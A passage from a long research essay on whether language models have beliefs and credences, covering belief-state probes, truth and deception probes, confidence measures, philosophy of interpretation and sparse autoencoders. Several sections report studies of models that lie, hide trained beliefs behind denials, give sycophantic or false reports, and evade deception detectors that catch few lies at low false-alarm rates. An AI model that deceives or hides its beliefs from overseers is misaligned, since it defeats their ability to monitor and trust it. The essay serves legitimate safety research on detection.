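Here cov is the direction's covariance with the belief state (how closely the two vary together), σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, and a second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, where the activations barely vary. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, more than 90% of the plain regression's squared weight was on a single direction along which the activations varied by about a billionth.

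So the network's predictions do depend on activations that encode the belief state, even though the most accurate probe did not identify them. This supports the claim that the network itself is uncertain about the machine, in the sense that it contains a distribution over the machine's states that largely determines its output. The network's activations still have definite values.

The experiment can't show everything the claim might suggest. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations after the last layer, before the network turns them into next-letter probabilities. In Mess3, each belief state has its own next-letter prediction, so changing the belief state at that point amounts to changing the prediction. A stronger test would change the belief state earlier in the network and also check the predictions for later letters.

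### Departures from the ideal observer

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one letter at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a single-layer transformer deals with this on Mess3. Its attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, starts from the average belief state and adds a separate correction for each letter so far, with smaller corrections for older letters. The resulting fractal differs from the one the belief states form, and the next step in the layer turns it into that one.

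The intermediate values are not yet probabilities. With the Mess3 settings given above, adding up the full corrections for two As in a row would give state A a value of 1.29, while Bayes' rule gives 0.975. A researcher describing the network's belief about the machine therefore needs to specify the point in the calculation at which it is measured.

A network's distribution can also leave out how the things it tracks are related. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a transformer was trained on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. A distribution over all the combinations of their states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions would need only 10. During training, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions. Separate distributions lose nothing if the processes are independent, but they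 can't represent links between them. For example, if two coins always match, giving each a 0.5 probability of heads leaves out the fact that they match. When the processes were linked in this way, the networks still learned separate distributions first and added dimensions only later in training. Until then, the uncertainty they represented differed from an ideal observer's.

### Belief states in language models

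Natural language has no known list of hidden states to compare a model with, so researchers have studied large models in several indirect ways. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a long series of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. Its activations lay on curved surfaces that corresponded to the curve's mean and spread.

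When the average of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 steps, the model's predicted mean soon followed. Its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. By then, an ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would still have estimated the mean at about 392. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal observer of this kind. But an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also have adjusted quickly, and Walker and colleagues stress that uncertainty always depends on what an observer assumes about the source.

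The predicted spread also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the source perfectly would predict a spread of 100, because the next number has yet to be drawn. The extra spread after the switch looks more like uncertainty about the source. Sarfati and colleagues steered the model's predictions from one mean towards another, and the predicted spread stayed closer to 100 when they followed the curved surface than when they moved in a straight line. But, like Emneby and colleagues, they made this change in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the output.

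In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden process to ordinary prose. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, a program pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the same feature with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text alone. A probe on the smaller model's activations identified the current feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. The probe matched the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49, but a control model reached 0.41 after training on text in which the feature could jump anywhere on the ring. Most of the R² score therefore came from recognising the current feature in recent words, and only a small part from having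 learned how the hidden process moves.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for belief states that no one had planted there, and found 13 groups of features whose activity fitted a triangle or a pyramid. If a position in such a shape stands for a distribution, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five, which seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson used groups to steer the model's writing, at 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

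More is known about whether a network uses its represented uncertainty when researchers design the task themselves. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. One version had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, more accurately in the first. Changing these beliefs in the first version also changed its recommendations to some extent, but no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Transferring beliefs from the first version to the second improved the second's performance, but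 not to the level of the first. The second version's recommendations also didn't use all the information in its own beliefs.

Training can make a network's decisions depend much less on part of its belief state while leaving that information readable. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict hidden processes, then trained them further on a task for which only part of the belief state mattered. To measure whether decisions still depended on the irrelevant part, they swapped in sequences that differed only in that part. After further training on example answers, decisions responded to the irrelevant part only 15% as much as before, though the portion of it that affects the next token was still 98% as readable. Other networks, trained with a method that penalised departures from the original model, earned the same reward, but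 their decisions responded to the irrelevant part as much as before.

Li and colleagues found a similar split in open language models. After further training, the models' belief states were still readable, but their choices between equally rewarded answers had changed. Li and colleagues also cite Balcells and colleagues (2026), who found that such models build up belief states for a new hidden process as they read its output, and that these belief states affect the models' predictions.

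## Whether a model believes a statement

Besides studying belief states, researchers claim that a language model believes a particular statement in the ordinary sense, often using a probe as evidence. For example, a researcher might give the model the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" and run a probe on its activations. If the probe outputs 0.9, the researcher reports that the model believes the sentence with a confidence of 0.9.

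The probe's output of 0.9, like any probe's output, is a fact about the network. Whether it also measures what the model believes depends on how the researcher trained the probe and on whether the model has beliefs at all.

### What a probe's 0.9 is calibrated against

Most truth probes use logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, take the activations h at the last token of a statement and subtract μ, their average over the training statements. The probe multiplies the result by a list of weights, w, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

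p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training adjusts w until the output is as close as possible to 1 for statements labelled true and to 0 for statements labelled false. Researchers call w a truth direction.

The labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. "Paris is in France" has the label 1 because Paris is in France. If the probe is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements it scores near 0.9 are true. That percentage is a frequency across inputs, and it depends on which statements the researchers collected. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, a probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would give the misconception a high score, and the calibration test would count that score as an error.

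### Two probes and one activation

The training data may also not determine which property a probe measures. Suppose a layer has only two activations, both with an average of zero. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not". Probe A has the weights (0, 2.2) and probe B has the weights (2.2, 0).

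| Statement | Activations | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A researcher who trains only on sentences without "not" can end up with probe A, because the first two rows give no reason to prefer either activation. A researcher who trains on all four kinds of sentence rules out probe A and gets probe B. For the same activations on "Paris is not in France", probe A gives 0.90 and probe B gives 0.10. Both calculations are correct, and they conflict only if both researchers describe the result as the model's confidence in the sentence.

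Real probes have failed in this way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found where in the network this happens. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain sentences about cities scored close to 1 on new plain sentences and close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same method worked for both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mostly reflect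 the form of the sentence and that the model computes whether it is true in later layers.

Adding more kinds of sentence solved the problem in the example, but researchers may not know which kinds they are missing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt contains a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true digit and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the required answer is always the true digit, so a probe trained on those conversations could be measuring either. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave every rival the false digit. The probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which could suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

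A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone. The result does not show that the model believed anything, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the digit from the prompt. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama 3.1 8B that both ranked new ally conversations perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

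### How the probes do on new kinds of lie

Researchers have tested whether a truth direction found with one kind of statement works for others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one of these did well on the other four. But it scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. It did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements the unexpected ones.

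A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists, even though training on one kind of statement may not find it. But the model may not use this direction. Pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. Emneby and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller network, where the direction found by the most accurate probe had almost no effect on the output.

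Deception probes, which aim to detect lies, have a mixed record. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have been shown to know. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each dataset so that 1% of honest answers would be wrongly flagged as lies. None of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

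A probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false reports by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, and only 18.9% at 1%. The deceptive runs came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of those runs. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal representations. A probe can detect deception well from the text alone, so its success does not prove that it measures the deceiving model's beliefs.

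Reported rates can also depend on how researchers set the cutoff. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a 2025 probe reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

### Three other ways to measure confidence

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its outputs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates three methods with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is and record the number it writes. Another is to ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often the model names Fincher. The third is to ask a yes-or-no question and look up the probability of "Yes" in the softmax output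 before the software samples a word.

The methods can give different results. Suppose a model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in only 70 of 100 replies at temperature 1, but writes "95%" when asked for its confidence. When asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", its next-word probabilities are 0.54 for "Yes", 0.06 for "Sure" and "Absolutely" together, 0.15 for "No", 0.20 for "Probably" and 0.05 for words that don't answer the question.

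| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Number the model writes | 0.95 |
| Agreement across replies | 70 / 100 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.54 + 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Share of "yes" among clear answers | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) | 0.80 |

Keeling and Street reject all three ways of using the probabilities of words. The probability of "Yes" leaves out other words with the same meaning. Adding the synonyms gives 0.60 for yes and 0.15 for no, which do not add up to 1. Dividing by the total solves that problem but ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. The model has a 0.20 probability of writing "Probably", and there is no obvious rule for combining that number with the confidence the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

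The figure of 0.70 depends on the temperature. If the model were choosing between two candidates for a single token, halving the temperature would square the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, and the model would name Fincher about 84 times in 100. It would be odd to conclude that the model had become surer about the film. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, without excluding any tokens. But they know of no mechanism that would make these frequencies match the model's credence.

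The 95% is also a sample, so the model might have written another number. Models have also learned from human text how people talk about their beliefs, which makes it harder to tell what such talk shows. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd, but they seemed to apply a learned rule about such sentences rather than reason about what the speaker believed.

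### Whether one of the numbers is right

Each number in the table correctly describes something the model does or calculates. The disagreement arises when people treat them all as measurements of one quantity, the model's credence that Fincher directed the film.

One way to choose between these measures is to check which best predicts whether the model's answers are correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement across replies had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it better separated right answers from wrong ones, but it took about ten times as much computation. Different measures have done best in other comparisons, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of comparison can change which measure looks better, even for the same answers. Across 10 tasks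 and 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak match between stated and internal confidence on individual questions.

A measure that predicts accuracy is useful, but it isn't necessarily a credence. An overconfident quiz player who is sure of every answer has high credences, which predict the player's accuracy badly. A friend who has watched the player for years may predict it much better, but the friend's estimate is not the player's credence.

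Another way is to look at how the network produces its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes between confidence that comes straight from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and confidence that comes from a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises evidence that models compute their stated confidence while answering and store it near the answer, and that it contains more information than the token probabilities. The paper also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the activations encode stated confidence and calibration (how likely the answer is to be correct) along directions at right angles to each other. If that is right, the network contains two definite quantities that could each reasonably be called its confidence, and measuring them more precisely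 would not settle which one should be.

A third approach treats every output as an imperfect measurement of one hidden number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, call this number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a and b are constants for each type of question. For example, if a is 0, b is 3 and z is 0.6, the model says yes about 77% of the time. A larger b brings the model closer to a strict rule of saying yes whenever z is above one half.

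Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models judged whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. In some questions they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision or offered a bet. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much worse for weaker models. In capable models, the stated probability was also a fairly good measure of z.

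In the *Fight Club* example, then, the question of which number is right may have an answer only for some models. If a capable model's 0.95, 0.70 and 0.54 all followed from the same z in regular ways, z would be a reasonable candidate for its credence. If no z predicted its other answers, there would be little reason to say that it had a definite credence about the film. Even when z predicts a model's answers well, it is a summary of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder did not look for z in the activations, and they leave open whether a z that predicts behaviour well is enough for a model to have beliefs.

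### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street separate three questions. The first is what scientists mean when they report a model's confidence. Keeling and Street think these scientists literally mean that the model is confident to some degree. Many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence, and distinguish this from imitating a person whose stated probabilities are accurate. That distinction would make no sense if "confidence" were only shorthand for token probabilities.

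The second question is whether such credences exist. Keeling and Street consider this plausible because credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a place that the model knows only from text. But the evidence is inconclusive. Truth probes succeed because activations carry information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could also work by detecting those desires.

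The third question is whether current methods would find a model's credences if it had any. Keeling and Street think the methods may well fail, for the reasons given above. On this view, someone who asks whether the right number for Fincher is 0.95 or 0.70 may not know the model's actual credence, and both numbers could be wrong. Or the model may have no credences, in which case there is no right number.

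Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state must also be defective when false to count as a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't believe anything. A model trained only to predict text does not meet this condition, because a false internal state is not defective if it helps to predict the next word. A model that was also trained with human feedback that rewarded truthful answers can meet it. Hofweber and colleagues define credence for such models using next-token probabilities, which is the kind of link that Keeling and Street find hard to justify.

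If whether a model has beliefs depends on its training history, an observer who knows the complete state of a run would also need to know how the weights came about. Two networks could have identical weights, one through training for truthfulness and the other by coincidence, and only the first would have beliefs.

*Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) distinguishes uncertain information in a system from uncertainty as the system's own attitude. A person may be completely sure that there is intelligent life on a distant planet even though their evidence leaves the question open. Similarly, a network trained on ambiguous data can still give a definite answer. Rosa argues that an internal state counts as the system's own uncertainty only if it also has the right effects, such as making the system hesitate before decisions that depend on the answer.

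Rosa's main example is a network inside a larger system. The network gives a claim a probability of 0.85, and the system treats everything above 0.8 as true, so it draws further conclusions from the claim and acts on it as if it were certain. Rosa finds it simpler to say that the system as a whole is not uncertain than to say that the network is uncertain and the system ignores this, because the 0.85 does not have the effects that uncertainty normally has. Rosa acknowledges the drawback that nobody can then criticise the system for ignoring its own uncertainty.

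The same could happen in a chatbot whose software always takes the most probable word. The chatbot in the *Fight Club* example would then answer "Yes" every time, though an engineer could still read the 0.54 from the computer's memory. By Rosa's standard, that number would be the chatbot's own uncertainty only if it also affected something else, such as whether the chatbot looked up the film before answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports evidence that confidence has such effects in language models.

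### When several beliefs fit the same behaviour

An older argument in philosophy suggests that even when a system has beliefs, there may be no single correct account of what they are. In 1960 Willard Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine argued that if the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match, both versions fit everything the speaker is disposed to say, and no further fact determines which is correct.

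Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, because someone who points to a lime and calls it a lemon may be wrong about the fruit or may use the word differently. In Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent and looks for the beliefs and desires that would best predict its behaviour. On Dennett's account, if two sets predict it equally well, there may be no deeper fact to decide between them.

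Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so knowing two helps us infer the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, but we know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes.

In one of their examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and asks for only a single letter. The model picks a wrong letter, although it would answer correctly without the threat. It may believe that another answer is correct and be trying to deceive the user. It may instead have read the prompt as an instruction to answer wrongly and obeyed it. Or it may be treating the exchange as fiction.

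More evidence can rule out some of these explanations, and to that extent the uncertainty is ordinary ignorance. For example, Gemma 3 27B often followed its wrong letter with a note that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive would not do. Quine's and Dennett's point concerns the uncertainty that would remain after every possible experiment. If two interpretations still fit everything, including what the model would do in every other situation, the case resembles the borderline heap, where everyone knows the number of grains.

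### The labels that a lie detector needs

These problems affect anyone testing a lie detector, because the test needs examples labelled as lies or honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues follow Liars' Bench and count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. They take the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how this works for models that have learned a user's gender and keep it secret. If such a model denies knowing the gender but parallel tests show that it knows, its denial counts as a lie.

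This method assumes that the belief stays the same from one context to the next. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption by instructing Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, even with direct questions. They also used prompts from the MASK benchmark, one of which casts the model as a guard with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. With these prompts, a single request to stop role-playing almost always brought back Gemini's usual identity. They conclude that the instruction about Qwen probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though someone comparing it with Gemini's usual answers would classify it as a lie.

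Wrong labels make a detector's score hard to interpret. Suppose a test contains 100 answers labelled as lies, but the model believed 30 of them. A detector that recognised every conflict between what the model believed and what it wrote would flag the other 70. It would be scored as missing 30% of lies, even though it missed none.

Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the model to believe a statement is false while making it. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to produce the sentence automatically.

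They therefore trained 13 models to write out their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and deny them in their answers. They trained one to believe that the user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, but in its answer it denied having any information.

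Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply instructed to lie. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs appear in their reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, because researchers can prove that a model has a hidden belief only if they can already detect it. Researchers can therefore test new detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

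### What causal role can settle

A realist about belief can reply that Quine and Davidson gave the interpreter too little evidence. Their interpreters observe behaviour, while engineers can read and change every activation. As David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Lewis proposed a version of the same project that counts internal mechanisms as evidence. On this approach, a model believes a statement if some internal state has that content and functions as a belief, for instance by guiding the model's inferences and choices across many tasks.

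This could settle the case of the hidden gender. Suppose researchers changed the activations that encode the user's gender from female to male, and the model then wrote "allé" in its translations and recommended different clothes, but still denied knowing the user's gender. It would be hard to argue that the model had only learned to recite a denial, because a model that stored a fixed answer to each question would have no single state with all of these effects.

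Identical replies can also come from measurably different internal states. In the dataset of denials, Al Zami and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had replied "I do not know the answer" 190 times, lying in 78 cases and answering honestly in 112. The researchers took 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same denials after all of them, and measured how the activations differed between the two sets. This difference separated the lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the method may partly detect the type of question.

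Smith and colleagues lean towards Dennett's view. They accept that an explicit internal representation of a statement might be enough for a model to believe it, but they do not think one is necessary. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents it, because it chooses each move through a separate search. A model's deception could be similar. Its behaviour would fit a pattern of false statements in pursuit of a goal, but researchers would find no single state inside it that they could identify as a belief or an intention. Whether the model was lying would then depend on whether lying requires such a state.

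Even complete causal evidence leaves some cases open. One internal state may control a model's answer, another its stated confidence, and a third may best predict whether the answer is true. Researchers could trace the effects of all three and still disagree about which is the belief, or whether the model has conflicting beliefs. They could also disagree about what the belief belongs to. When Smolin and Wilder let models reason before answering, the inferred beliefs changed as the models reasoned, so a belief may belong to one conversation rather than to the model in general.

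The exact content of a belief can be unsettled too, even in people. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone arrives at the office and realises they left their keycard at home. They believe it is at home, but it may be impossible to say whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Suppose a model writes that a key is "at home" and later searches a simulated bedroom before the kitchen. Its activations would explain why it searched in that order, but they need not settle whether it had believed the key was in the bedroom.

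## Which features an activation contains

To change what a network represents about a user's gender, researchers first have to find the feature that represents it. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and many different sets of directions can add up to the same activation. One analysis might include a feature for "Einstein", while an equally accurate one has separate features for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". One of these analyses may be mistaken, or there may be no fact about which is right.

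### More features than neurons

Many neurons, the single units of a network that each have their own activation, respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars. The simplest list of features, with one for each neuron, would therefore not separate these things.

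The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works well if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features, X, Y and Z, whose directions are 120° apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only X is present, with an amount of 1, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction and adding up the products. This gives 1 for X and −0.5 for each of Y and Z. Setting negative sums to zero, as many networks do, removes both errors.

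If X and Y are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer computes 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, X and Y occur together in only 1 in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small networks trained on sparse inputs. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) later derived limits on the error of such networks. In similar experiments by Longon and colleagues, networks with 32 neurons represented nearly all 64 features.

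Activations in superposition contain a definite set of features. The activations (0.5, 0.87) are the sum of two vectors, and both features are present at once. This differs from a "superposition of characters", which is a probability distribution over alternatives. It is hard to work out which vectors went into the sum from the sum alone, because a single feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would have produced the same activations.

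### Rebuilding activations from a few features

The standard tool for working backwards is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list of feature values, z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, and adds up the results to rebuild the activations:

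ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. The directions together form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Feature values can't be negative, and every direction has a length of 1, since longer directions would allow smaller values and so reduce the penalty. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input.

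Suppose a network with two neurons has the activations (0.3, 0.4) for a picture of a blue square and (0.3, 0) for a blue circle. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square". Dictionary B has (0.6, 0.8) for "blue square" and (0.8, −0.6) for "blue but not square".

| Picture | Values in dictionary A | Penalty | Values in dictionary B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.3 "blue", 0.4 "square" | 0.7λ | 0.5 "blue square" | 0.5λ |
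| Blue circle | 0.3 "blue" | 0.3λ | 0.18 "blue square", 0.24 "blue but not square" | 0.42λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both pictures' activations exactly, so only the penalty differs. Dictionary B has the lower penalty for the blue square, and dictionary A for the blue circle. Which dictionary has the lower total penalty therefore depends on how often each kind of picture occurs in the training data. Two researchers could know the exact activations and still disagree about whether they contain a feature for "blue".

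The value of 0.3 for "blue" is an amount, not the probability that the feature is present. If it were a probability, and a present feature had an amount of 1, the activations would be (1, 0.4) in 30% of cases and (0, 0.4) in the rest, but they are (0.3, 0.4) every time. If the activations were ten times as large, the value would be 3, which is impossible for a probability. An amount can encode a probability, as in the activations of the Mess3 network, but researchers need separate evidence to show that it does.

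### Same data, different random start

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers that depend on a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed affects which features the autoencoder learns. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

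The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with a partner in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, and a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

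Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of this feature predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, also reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds.

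The 42% is a frequency across the features of two dictionaries, not the probability that any given feature is real. A consistent bias in the method could make a feature recur with every seed, and a real feature could be missing from most dictionaries because it is rare in the data.

### Looking for a canonical list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight GPT-2 autoencoders ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

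Researchers tested completeness by "stitching" features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something already there, and the researchers can replace its counterparts with it. Of the 1,536 features in one larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

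Larger dictionaries added missing features, but they also contained some features that each resembled several features of a smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favours using fewer active features. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, can describe every coloured shape with one active feature instead of two.

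Researchers tested whether an autoencoder's features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on its 49,152 feature directions. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the feature for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time.

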